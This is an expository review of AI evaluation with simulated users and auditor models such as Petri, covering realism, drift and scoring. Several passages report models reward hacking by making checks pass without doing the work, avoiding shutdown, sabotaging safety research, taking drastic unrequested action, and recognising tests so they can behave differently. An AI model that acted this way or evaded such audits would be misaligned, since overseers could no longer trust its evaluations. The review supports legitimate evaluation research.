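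The first figure looks too low if it refers to whole conversations. In the detailed results, the simulator conveyed exactly one complete piece 96% of the time. If its errors were independent, about 18% of five-turn conversations would contain at least one. Most of these errors would do little harm, since the simulator sometimes corrected an omission later and some errors only gave away too much. The researchers judged that 97.8% of the conversations were still valid, and the rest were too few to account for a loss of 39%.

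The study also has evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the transcripts. No language model played the user in the caption and summary tasks, so nothing was reworded a second time. Scores still fell by about 30% on captions and 40% on summaries, averaged over the models tested. These tasks are scored differently from the others, but the loss can clearly occur without a careless simulator.

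Another condition, RECAP, adds a last message that repeats all the pieces, so the target model ends up with everything in the CONCAT list even if the simulator left something out earlier. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 with the list, 59.1 in conversation and 76.6 after the recap. The remaining 14-point gap between the list and the recap must come from the earlier conversation. Laban and colleagues found that models often attempt a full answer too early, assume the missing details and then stick to their own mistakes.

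Spreading a task over a conversation does not hurt performance if the parts can be handled separately. When the researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translate a document two sentences at a time, neither did noticeably worse than when given the whole document at once. Performance suffers when a detail that arrives late, such as the melting snowballs, changes an answer the model has already started to build.

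Much of the loss comes from inconsistency. The researchers ran each model ten times on each instruction, and defined its aptitude as its 90th-percentile score and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Some of this unreliability comes from the simulator, which also picks its words partly at random. When GPT-4o mini was tested at temperature zero, its unreliability was 51.0 with the simulator's temperature at 1 and 30.5 with the simulator's temperature at zero. The simulator's temperature had a much smaller effect on GPT-4o.

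The 39% is not an estimate of what people lose in ordinary use. Giving one fact per message is extreme, and real users can write the whole request in one message. However, a smaller experiment with two models found losses even when the task came in only two pieces. The researchers expect real conversations to go worse, because their simulated users never lose patience and always supply everything in the end. The scoring was also generous, since a model could answer after every piece and needed only one correct attempt.

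Newer models do a little better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports on a 2026 rerun by Laban's team, in which the accuracy loss fell from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the article describes the new figure as relative to CONCAT, while the 39% was relative to the original instructions. Measured against CONCAT, the old loss would have been about 36%.

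### Simulated customers compared with people

Laban and colleagues use their simulator to study models and do not claim that it behaves like a person. Readers may take tau-bench scores, however, to mean that an agent that serves simulated customers well will serve real ones well. Seshadri and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o as the agent. Across tau-bench's 115 retail tasks, it succeeded in 67.0% to 75.9% of conversations, depending on which model played the customer. With human participants in the United States, it succeeded in 45.2%.

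These figures differ by more than 20 points partly because they come from different sets of tasks. To choose tasks for the participants, the researchers ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six groups by the number of successes, from none to five, and took three tasks from each group. This selection fixed the simulated success rate on the 18 tasks at 50.0%, and the agent did about 5 points worse with people.

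The researchers also compared the success rates group by group. Their measure, adapted from work on whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is

ECE = Σᵢ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ is the success rate with people in group i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the group's share of the human conversations. For US participants, the average mismatch was 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, it managed only 39.0%. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make agents look too weak on the hardest tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones.

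The conclusion about the hardest tasks is doubtful because the simulated rates come from the same five runs that sorted the tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 20% of the time in the long run. It has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵), which would put the task in the lowest group with a recorded rate of zero. If the researchers ran that group again with the same simulator, the agent would sometimes succeed. In the top group, some tasks got five successes through luck, and a second set of runs would include some failures. This regression to the mean would make people look different from the simulator at both extremes even if they behaved identically.

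If the true success rates of tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, tasks with no successes in five runs have an average true rate of 14%, and tasks with five successes average 86%. Because of this effect, a new set of simulated conversations would differ from the recorded rates by 8.6 points on average over the six groups, more than half of the 15.1 points reported for people. The effect would be smaller if the agent nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed the others, but sampling error in the human results would add to the mismatch, because positive and negative differences don't cancel when their absolute values are averaged.

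One of the researchers' checks suggests that the groups are unstable. They told the simulator to be less polite and ran each of the 18 tasks five more times, and 11 tasks moved to a different group. They take this as a sign that the estimated difficulty depends on the prompt. But under the same assumption of evenly spread rates, about 11 of the 18 tasks would change groups even if they reran the tasks with the original prompt. Overall success fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of three conversations out of 90.

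Regression explains little of the mismatch in the 60% group, since it should have moved those tasks by only about 3 points. Participants did much worse than the simulated customers on these tasks, but there were only three, so one or two unusual ones could be responsible. The direction of the overall 5-point gap is probably right, but its size is not well measured. When the researchers gave the simulator names and home cities from India, Kenya or Nigeria, the agent's success on the same tasks ranged from 47.8% to 55.6%.

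### Who the customer is

The differences between groups of participants don't depend on the sorting, since the groups worked from the same pool of tasks. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Seshadri and colleagues recruited by race and dialect together, so their comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to dialect alone.

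A single simulated customer would not have revealed this gap, because its success rate of 50.0% is almost the same as the first group's and more than 10 points too high for the second. The agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, when serving speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0% of tasks, against 25.2%). Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap in success was 19 points, but the smaller group had only 22 people. The researchers found no significant differences among young adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

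Telling the simulator where the customer comes from did not reliably help. Giving customers Indian names and homes in Mumbai brought its results 7.9 points closer to those of Indian participants on the calibration measure, but giving them Kenyan names and homes in Nairobi moved its results 8.6 points further from those of Kenyan participants. Both changes include noise from sorting the tasks again. The researchers saw no obvious national stereotypes in the messages, so it isn't clear what the simulator did differently.

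### Realistic customers and obedient ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison, in which 451 people worked through all 165 tau-bench tasks, with three people per task, and 31 simulators were tested on the same tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and had a higher success rate with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as an "easy mode" because they share information readily, stay polite and rarely complain.

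The differences in behaviour are large. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, and people were polite in 15.3%. The researchers turn each such pair into a similarity score,

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate. For politeness, GPT-4o gets 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48 out of 100. They average these scores within four areas of behaviour, then combine them with a measure of how well the success rates match and another of how well the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0 overall. When the researchers compared groups of participants with each other in the same way, people scored 92.7.

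This study handles task difficulty better than *Lost in Simulation* does. It measures a task's difficulty by the agent's average success across all the simulators, so one simulator's lucky runs hardly affect how the tasks are sorted. The researchers also report how much the groups of people disagreed with each other, which provides a baseline for the noise. The average mismatch was 8.1 points between groups of people, 9.6 between GPT-4o and people, and 17.2 between GPT-5.1 and people. By this measure, GPT-4o predicts success with people nearly as well as another group of people does.

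Style and outcome may therefore be less closely related than the phrase "easy mode" suggests. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt telling GPT-5 mini to behave more like the participants. Some of its habits became more like theirs, but on the 50 tasks tested its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the mismatch in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation gave the agent lower success rates than people did. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following the brief, since the models weren't more realistic in other respects.

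Following the brief may also explain much of the difference between people and ordinary simulators. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and decided who was at fault:

| Who caused the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

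People caused failures more often than simulators did, because they misread the brief or carried out only part of it. An agent can therefore fail with a person without having done anything wrong. The simulators passed on the task more reliably than the participants, even if they were worse at imitating customers. Evaluators should prefer simulators when testing whether an agent can carry out a clear request, but not when predicting how it will do in a real shop.

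If these failures are typical, however, about a fifth of all simulated conversations failed at least partly because of the simulator, given that half failed overall. This is much worse than the error rates other researchers found by checking simulated replies one at a time, such as the 4 bad replies out of 312 in *AppWorld-UL*. The tests differ, and one bad reply is enough to ruin a long conversation. Tau-bench also lets the simulator decide far more than Laban and colleagues do.

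The scoring also makes the human results look worse. After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed the task. In 70.6% of the conversations that tau-bench scored as failures, the participant said it had. Some of these people were probably too generous or didn't notice a mistake in the order. But a person can also accept a reasonable alternative that the brief doesn't mention, which the database check counts as a failure. The 63.6% therefore measures how often the agent and a role-playing participant together reached one prescribed result, which isn't quite the same as how often the agent served a customer well.

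To make simulators more realistic, Zhu, Tan and colleagues extracted 7,275 behavioural profiles from more than 14,000 real conversations between people and chatbots, and had simulators follow them (*RealUserSim*, 2026). They argue that models often exaggerate written directions, so that a simulated customer told to be impatient may become absurdly impatient. In a test on 600 conversations, the profiles raised the rate at which simulators matched real users across five aspects of behaviour from 24.2% to 45.3%. On tau-bench, using the profiles lowered agents' average success by 3.2 to 3.5%.

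That fall is consistent with ordinary simulators being too easy, but it doesn't show that the new scores are closer to those with people. An agent also succeeds less often when the simulator forgets its instructions, as happened with the specially trained models in the study by Zhou and colleagues. The profiles also come from people chatting with a general assistant, and someone who wants a refund may behave differently.

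### A simulated user who changes with the agent

Evaluators often use one simulator to compare two agents and assume that both agents meet the same customer. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that this assumption can fail even if the simulator, prompt and persona are identical, a problem they call user drift.

In their example, two health coaches each talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. One coach uses technical language about training, and the other talks about exercise in general terms. A real man would be equally fit whichever coach he got, but the persona doesn't say how fit the man is, so the simulator fills this in from the conversation. It may play a serious athlete with the first coach and a less active man with the second. If the second man reports being more satisfied, the evaluator can't tell whether the second coach was better or the man was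 just easier to please.

Let L be the traits in the persona, X all of the user's traits, A the agent, and Y the user's verdict. In a randomised trial with people, the average verdict on agent a is

∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] P(X | L) dX.

With a simulated user, it is

∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] P(X | A = a, L) dX.

The formulas differ only in the last factor. In the trial, people are assigned to agents at random, so the mix of people doesn't depend on the agent. In the simulation, the language model infers what kind of person is speaking from text that includes the agent's words. Lin and colleagues compare this to an observational study in which athletes choose the technical coach themselves.

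They test for drift with questions whose answers the agent should not be able to change, such as the user's race or citizenship. Epidemiologists call these negative control outcomes. For each persona, the researchers compare the distributions of answers Z under the two agents:

TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(Z = z | A = 1, L) − P(Z = z | A = 0, L)|.

This total variation distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. If 60% of the simulated users say they are conservative after talking to one agent and 40% after talking to the other, and the rest say they are liberal, the distance is 0.2. Chance alone keeps the measured value above zero. With 30 conversations per agent, as in most of their experiments, the distance for a yes/no question with evenly split answers would average about 0.1 even without drift.

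In one set of experiments, the simulated user asked an agent for a book or film recommendation and later said how likely they were to read or watch it. Secret instructions made one version of the agent praise the title and the other criticise it. In another set, the user answered opinion questions after a leading statement. Lin and colleagues report substantial differences in the control answers for most of the six models they tested. Two older and smaller models drifted very little in the film experiment. The researchers expected this because a model that infers less from the conversation should drift less.

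The control questions that detect the most drift are often the ones for which drift is hardest to distinguish from an ordinary effect of the conversation. A change in a simulated user's race must be an artefact, but real people might also describe their politics differently after reading a leading statement. In the book experiment, demographic answers hardly changed for some models, and a question closer to the topic, whether the user had heard of the book before, revealed more drift. The answer to that question should be fixed before the conversation starts, but a person who has just discussed a book at length could misunderstand it.

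The remedy is to specify more of the persona so that the simulator has less to fill in. After the simulated user has talked with both agents, Lin and colleagues ask it about further traits, pick one of the answers at random and add it to the persona for both. They then rerun the experiment and repeat the process until the control answers differ less. Adding region, income, education and marital status sometimes made drift worse, but adding religion and questions tailored to the topic usually reduced it, and the estimated effect of the agent changed at first and then settled. The method helped little with GPT-OSS 20B in the conversations about books and films.

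A drawback of more detailed personas is that each added trait narrows the range of people the simulator plays. In a test like tau-bench, the brief already fixes what the customer wants, so the simulator has less room to drift. It could still drift in traits that the brief leaves open, such as patience or willingness to accept a substitute. A curt agent might then meet a more irritable customer than a friendly agent does. Some of that difference is fair, since real customers react to rudeness too. It becomes drift when the agent's curtness leads the simulator to play someone who was irritable to begin with.

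The profiles in *RealUserSim* make a simulated user write more like a real one, but the simulated user can still drift, behaving like a different realistic person when the agent changes. The profiles might reduce this drift as a side effect by holding more of the user's habits constant, but the researchers would have to test that with control questions like those Lin and colleagues use.

### People as relays

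People leave out information even when they have the complete task. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which paid participants had to convey fully specified questions through a chat window. The participants passed on all the information only 34% of the time.

In the Oxford-led study by Bean and colleagues, models did much worse when members of the public described the medical scenarios to them than when the models received the scenarios directly. The direct score is better for a researcher who wants to know how much medicine a model has learned, because the participants' omissions distort the result. But a health service that is thinking of offering the chatbot to patients needs to measure the effect of such omissions, because its patients will leave things out too.

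The model also has some influence over what people leave out. A doctor who hears "I have a bad headache" asks when it started and whether the patient has a stiff neck. A chatbot that asks the same questions can recover much of what the first message lacked, while one that answers at once has only that message to work with. Evaluators who remove the human relay to get a cleaner score, and give the model the full scenario directly, can't measure this difference because there is nothing left to ask.

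A loss should count in the score only if the intended users would cause it too. The participants in all of these studies worked from a script. Someone who has only read about a sudden headache may forget to mention that it was sudden, while a person who has just developed one is unlikely to forget but may not realise that it matters. Shoppers who want their own thermostat exchanged will probably be more attentive than people paid to play that role. Scripted participants may therefore make some mistakes that real users wouldn't, which could make the score too low.

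For the same reason, it isn't enough for a simulator to match the average human score. Suppose a simulated patient drops a third of the symptoms at random, and the chatbot's success falls to the same level as with people. Real patients don't forget at random, and may reliably mention the pain but leave out the medicine they took for it. A chatbot that has learned to ask about medicines would then help them much more than the simulated test suggests.

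## Auditor models that turn instructions into probes

A user simulator receives a brief that specifies what the customer wants. An auditor model receives only a seed instruction, often a few sentences long, and has to invent the user, the task and the setting. In Petri, the auditor also makes up the result when the target model opens a file or runs a command.

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 with 111 seed instructions. In January 2026, version 2.0 added 70 more seeds and a filter for implausible messages. Version 3.0 came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Version 3.0 makes the auditor and the target separate components, so researchers can adjust each one independently.

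### From a seed instruction to a score

In the account that Meridian Labs gives, an audit has six steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction describing the scenario to test.
2. The auditor plans the scenario, writes the target's system message, declares any tools the target can use and sends the first user message.
3. The target replies or calls a tool.
4. The auditor reads this and writes the next user message or the tool's result. No real code runs.
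5. If the target refuses or gives a lukewarm answer, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. The target loses everything after that point, but the auditor remembers the abandoned branch.
6. When the auditor ends the conversation or reaches the turn limit, a judge model reads the transcript, scores it from 1 to 10 on each of a list of dimensions, and cites the messages behind each score.

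Meridian Labs' guide to the current version, *Inspect Petri*, lists 38 built-in dimensions and a default limit of 30 turns. Most dimensions concern the target's behaviour, such as sycophancy. A few concern the audit itself, including whether the auditor ran a valid scenario, and evaluators should check these before trusting the rest.

Seeds differ greatly in how much they leave to the auditor. One example in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) has the auditor communicate only in up and down arrows and try to get the target to misbehave. Another specifies a hospital's AI system, a memo about costs and the path of the file that controls monitoring. The most tightly scripted example gives the auditor a true/false logic question to pass on word for word. The auditor's only writing of its own is an altered version of the target's reasoning that supports the opposite answer. It then asks the question again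 with the altered reasoning in place.

Anthropic recommended detailed seeds because the models of 2025 were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. Naming the behaviour under test helps the auditor find a strategy, but can also lead it to push the target towards that behaviour in unnatural ways.

### What the auditor adds to one seed

The seed about the manic episode is short enough to compare line by line with what the target receives. Meridian Labs illustrates it with messages that an auditor might send:

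| In the seed | In the target's conversation | Added by the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| A user near the start of a manic episode, with no insight into it | "I've been up for two days" and a newly discovered purpose in life | The symptoms |
| "Irrational or destructive plans" | Emptying a savings account tonight and driving to Nevada | The money, the deadline and the destination |
| An attempt to win the target's support | A request for help planning the trip | The kind of support |
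| A normal system prompt | "You are a helpful assistant" | The wording |
| Rollback if the target declines | A spontaneous road trip, with no mention of the savings | The milder version |

Each detail the auditor adds affects what the test measures. Two days without sleep is a strong hint of mania, so leaving it out would make the problem harder to recognise. The request for a travel plan lets the target help without praising the idea, which a judge may or may not count as sycophancy. A different auditor could have followed the seed just as well by writing a user who is about to resign and wants feedback on the resignation letter. A target could easily do better on one version than on the other.

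In the sample verdict, the judge gives the target 6 out of 10 for sycophancy because it helped once the auditor had softened the request, "despite flags in the original user message". This reason is questionable because, if the auditor rolled back and replaced the original message, the target could no longer see it when it offered to help. The judge reads every branch, so it has to keep track of which warnings the target could still see.

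### One seed, several tests

Two audits from the same seed can differ because the auditors make different choices. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave identical seeds to two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5. One seed was about reward hacking, in this case making a software project's checks report success without doing the work. The target model DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 1.7 on the 10-point scale with GPT-5.6 as the auditor and 3.9 with Grok.

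The auditor's standing instructions can also affect how it presents a task. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*, wanted harmless research tasks to compare with ones that might tempt a model to sabotage. One harmless task was to improve a model's performance in maths. The auditor changed it into teaching models to solve homework problems instead of offering pedagogical advice, and target models sometimes refused to take part. A line in the auditor's general prompt gave finding misalignment as its ultimate goal, which sometimes led the auditor to make benign tasks look worrying. When the researchers removed such pressure, refusals fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for a preview version of Opus 4.5.

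The target's replies also shape the test. Anthropic wanted to test whether models would report wrongdoing on their own initiative, but early versions of the auditor sometimes gave the target the role of an assistant. A target in that role would raise its concern with the user and wait for instructions. The auditor would then ask something like "Are there any authorities that should know?", so the test measured whether the target would follow a hint. A model that acted immediately would never have received the hint, so models that behaved differently in the first few turns would have taken different tests.

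Some auditors also make basic mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, confused itself with the target in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%.

### Giving the auditor extra materials

Slater and colleagues' main experiment varied what the auditor could read while it planned. In one condition it had only the seed and Petri's usual instructions. In another it also had a real codebase, a small open-source tool that checks database scripts for security problems. In a third it could look through transcripts of the same target model taking an existing benchmark for a similar behaviour, together with the abstract of the benchmark's paper.

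Besides reward hacking, the seeds covered harmful compliance (building something harmful because it looks like part of a legitimate task) and sycophancy (endorsing a defective code change). Both auditors tested Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the researchers planned 20 audits for each combination of auditor, target, behaviour and material. Three judge models scored each transcript, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

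They fitted an ordinal logistic model, as in the study of assertions and questions. The table gives the odds of a higher score relative to no material, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Behaviour | Real codebase | Past transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.28 (0.15–0.52) | 24.7 (12.4–49.2) |
| Harmful compliance | 0.44 (0.20–0.97) | 1.00 (0.45–2.20) |
| Sycophancy | 0.85 (0.49–1.49) | 1.55 (0.90–2.65) |

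For reward hacking, the effects are very large. The average scores make them easier to picture:

| Auditor and target | No material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6, Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok, DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok, Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

With the same seed and target, an evaluator who used Grok to audit Grok could have reported almost no reward hacking or an alarming amount of it, depending on the codebase. The codebase made little difference when GPT-5.6 was the auditor, but those scores were already so close to the minimum of 1 that they could hardly fall.

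Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on the other two behaviours. For harmful compliance, they could analyse only the audits that Grok ran, because safeguards blocked GPT-5.6's requests in two of the three conditions. The codebase seemed to lower harmful compliance scores in these audits, but the effect was no longer significant after correcting for the testing of two materials.

For sycophancy, the average hides the fact that some models' scores rose while others' fell. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor and no extra material, DeepSeek scored 5.70 and Grok 3.35, so Grok looked clearly less sycophantic. With the codebase, DeepSeek scored 4.10 and Grok 5.00. Each figure comes from 20 audits, so the new order could be due to chance, but Grok no longer had a clear advantage. An auditor's scores may therefore not be reliable even for ranking models.

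### Why the transcripts raised the scores

When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor only the benchmark's abstract, reward hacking rose nearly as much as it did with the transcripts. Most of the transcripts' effect therefore came from something simpler than information about the target's weaknesses.

That benchmark, ImpossibleBench, gives models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so that no model can pass honestly. The original seed was only about what a coding agent does when its work fails the project's checks, and didn't require the checks to be impossible to pass. An auditor that had read the abstract, which explains the benchmark's method, could set a task that the target could pass only by cheating. The scores may have risen because the auditor was now testing how models respond to impossible tasks, which is narrower than what the seed described.

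A follow-up experiment fits this explanation. The researchers took five seeds from another study, all of which already told the auditor to include an impossible test, and the transcripts no longer raised the scores. If the auditor had been learning about each target's habits from the transcripts, they should still have helped. The new seeds also differed in other ways, so the result could have other causes, and the researchers note that a better way of presenting transcripts might work.

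The effect of the codebase is harder to explain. Slater and colleagues suggest that it may tie the auditor to a setting that doesn't suit the test, or that a more realistic setting makes the target less willing to cheat. The judges' ratings partly support the second idea. With Grok as the auditor, the codebase raised realism by more than a point for both targets, and reward hacking fell. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, the audits were already realistic and produced little hacking. However, the three judges barely agreed about realism. The transcripts also sharply raised reward hacking in Grok's audits while hardly changing realism, so realism can't be the only factor affecting reward hacking.

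### Measuring realism

Asking a model to rate the realism of a single transcript isn't a reliable check, since models sometimes confidently label real conversations as tests. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, therefore use a comparison. A judge model receives one audit transcript and one transcript from real use, and ranks them by realism. The realism win rate of audit a, measured against N real transcripts, is

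W(a) = (1/N) Σⱼ 1[the judge ranks a as more realistic than real transcript j],

where the term in brackets counts 1 if true and 0 if false. A judge that couldn't tell the two apart would give a rate of about 50%.

In each condition, the researchers ran 50 audits from five reward-hacking seeds, with Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge. Ordinary Petri audits had an average win rate of 4.6% against the first author's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When the auditor could copy or adapt real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, the rate rose to 32.8%. The judge flagged audits as "too clean" much less often, but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a real codebase gives the auditor more to keep track of.

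The more realistic audits didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. The model may behave the same whether or not it suspects a test. But it may also change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain, and 32.8% is still well short of 50%. The experiment could also have missed an effect, because two groups of 50 audits would not reliably reveal a change of less than about 20 percentage points if the true rate of cheating was near half.

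This result seems to conflict with the suppression that Slater and colleagues found, but the scoring explains some of the difference. In the realism study, the judge gave a yes or no verdict on whether the target cheated. The seeds told the auditor to try different phrasings if the target behaved well, so the judge counted cheating only if the user had not relaxed the ban on changing the tests. When Slater and colleagues reran these seeds with their own targets and scored the audits from 1 to 10, real materials lowered the scores for three of the four auditor–target pairs. On the yes/no scale, the same audits showed only a hint of a decline.

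### When the task gives the test away

Real materials don't help much if the situation itself is suspicious. Kissane and colleagues tried a seed in which the target learns that it will soon be shut down and has the means to prevent it. The win rate stayed near zero when they added real materials. Rewriting the seed to make the situation more plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten seed raised it to 19.3%. Supplying example messages from real users helped little in single-message sycophancy tests, which have no software environment to improve.

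In a check on the method, the judge compared real transcripts with each other and tended to pick those with harmful requests as tests. A low win rate for a dangerous scenario may therefore reflect how rare such situations are, and an evaluator who required a 50% win rate would have to stop testing for them.

For version 2.0 of Petri, Anthropic combined rewritten seeds with a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor, and signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models fell by a median of 47.3%. Several models also scored lower on unprompted initiative, but this doesn't mean they had become more restrained. In the transcripts, some seemed not to have noticed the opportunity to misbehave, because the new scenarios placed it later and among routine material.

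### Realism that the target helps to write

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) spent more computation on every message. In their main version of "critique refinement", the auditor drafts four candidates for its next action. A second copy of the target model criticises each draft for sounding like a test, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks whichever version seems closer to real use. After two rounds, the four remaining versions are compared in pairs, and the winner is used in the audit.

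Their other method, DISH, runs the target inside a real agent program such as Claude Code, so the system prompt and tool definitions are genuine. The auditor still makes up what happens. The table gives the realism win rates before and after each change. The two halves of the table use different sets of seeds, so figures in one half can't be compared with figures in the other.

| Target | Critique refinement, 149 seeds | DISH, coding seeds |
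|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

The coding experiments used only 12 original seeds, so the researchers added a rephrased version of each to make the results depend less on exact wording. This helps, but it adds no new scenarios. With so small a sample, only the DISH gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Combining DISH with a version of critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every target.

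Making the audits more realistic also made them less faithful to the seed. For GPT-5.5, a judge's rating of this faithfulness fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers traced the drop to GPT-5.5's role as critic. Only about 9% of its critiques took the test's purpose into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's, so its advice often steered the auditor towards a believable conversation about something else. The relay in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* had a similar weakness, because it also selected rewrites for how real they looked.

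Even when the audits stayed on topic, they became longer and more gradual, and the harm became less obvious. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for three targets and fell for GPT-5.5. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5's worst behaviour had largely been drastic action that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator. This usually happened when there was documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to appeal to. The realistic audits never combined all three conditions, so GPT-5.5's lower score is at least partly due to an easier test.

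Letting the target criticise its own audit also adapts each model's test to what that model considers realistic. This is useful to an evaluator who worries that a particular model will recognise tests, but it makes models harder to compare. Ahlqvist and colleagues note that a target could in principle collude with its copy, though they saw no sign of this.

### Real tasks in a simulated setting

The case study by Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute centres on the difference between a suspicious task and an unconvincing environment. To separate the two, they collected real Claude Code sessions from inside the institute and had a language model summarise what each user wanted. An auditor then re-created the tasks from the summaries. The tasks were therefore ordinary, but the user and the tool results were simulated, so any remaining difference from the real sessions should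 come mainly from the simulation.

The target models worked within a scaffold that the institute had built by studying how Claude Code communicates with Anthropic's servers. Given a real session and a simulated one, most models did worse than chance at identifying the test, and the best was right 62% of the time. When the researchers used the same scaffold for scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, all the models spotted the tests more easily. The models often mentioned in their reasoning how sensitive and high-stakes the situation was.

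This is good evidence that the scaffold had removed most of the obvious flaws for the models of late 2025, at least on everyday coding tasks. It doesn't establish that the sabotage tests predict behaviour in real use. Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task need not invalidate a test, because the same task would cause the same suspicion in real use. That is reasonable for tasks that will occur in real use, but some may never occur outside a test.

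Newer models seem harder to fool. Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created 50 real Claude Code tasks from their opening messages and compared each audit with the original session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method alone raised the realism win rate to 20%. The best detector in the institute's study was 62% accurate, which corresponds to a win rate of 38%. The scaffolds and the real sessions differed, so better detection may not explain the whole gap.

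### Adaptive auditors and fixed probes

The best argument for an adaptive auditor is that an agent's behaviour is hard to script in advance. A fixed test needs a prepared response for every file the target might open, whereas an auditor can make one up on the spot. An auditor is also much faster to set up. Anthropic used one to rebuild its experiment with altered reasoning in about 15 minutes, after spending more than an afternoon on the original.

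Gradual approaches can also uncover behaviour that a list of blunt requests would miss, so testing only with blunt requests can make a model look safer than it is. In the audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 refused when the harm was stated openly, as in the ordinary audits, but went along with it when the auditor placed it inside routine work, often after the model had identified the problem in its own reasoning.

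Fixed probes are better for comparing models because every model receives the same text. With an auditor, even the number of attempts can vary. Souly and colleagues report results for the last branch of each audit, for any branch, and as an average over all branches. The choice of measure can affect how models compare. When Ahlqvist and colleagues let the auditor use many more turns, it typically produced nine branches for Opus 4.8 and five for GPT-5.5. If each branch had an independent 10% chance of misbehavior for both models, about 61% of Opus 4.8's audits would contain at least one bad branch, compared with 41% of GPT-5.5's, while the average over branches would be 10% for both.

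Averaging solves only part of the problem because the branches aren't random samples. The auditor chooses each new approach after the last one fails, so a cautious target may face harder tests than a compliant one. Anthropic averaged its first results over five auditors and five judges, which makes them less dependent on any one auditor, but each target still influenced its own questions. Anthropic describes Petri as "not primarily built to be a benchmark", and the evidence supports that caution.

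An evaluator can use an auditor to find a behaviour and a more controlled test to measure it. To study whistleblowing this way, Anthropic researchers read transcripts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked out four scenario features that seemed to matter, and varied them in controlled comparisons. Models acted on their own much more often when they had autonomy and a goal that conflicted with the wrongdoing. They also sometimes reported companies for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the sea, which suggests that they were responding partly to how the story was set up.

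Petri has settings that limit the auditor's freedom. According to Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri*, an evaluator can supply the system message, give the target a fixed set of tools and turn rollback off. The auditor would still write the user's messages, but two targets would at least start with the same system message and tools.

An evaluator can also replay a transcript, keeping a promising audit up to the decisive message and having several models answer from there. All of them then face identical text, and the evaluator can sample many replies from each. However, the earlier replies came from another model, so a target may have to continue from statements it would not have made. The recording also stops being useful once the new target acts differently from the original. If it opens a different file, for example, the saved result is for the wrong file. According to Meridian Labs' changelog,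 Petri can stop with an error when a replay departs from the recorded steps, which is safer than continuing with replies that no longer fit.

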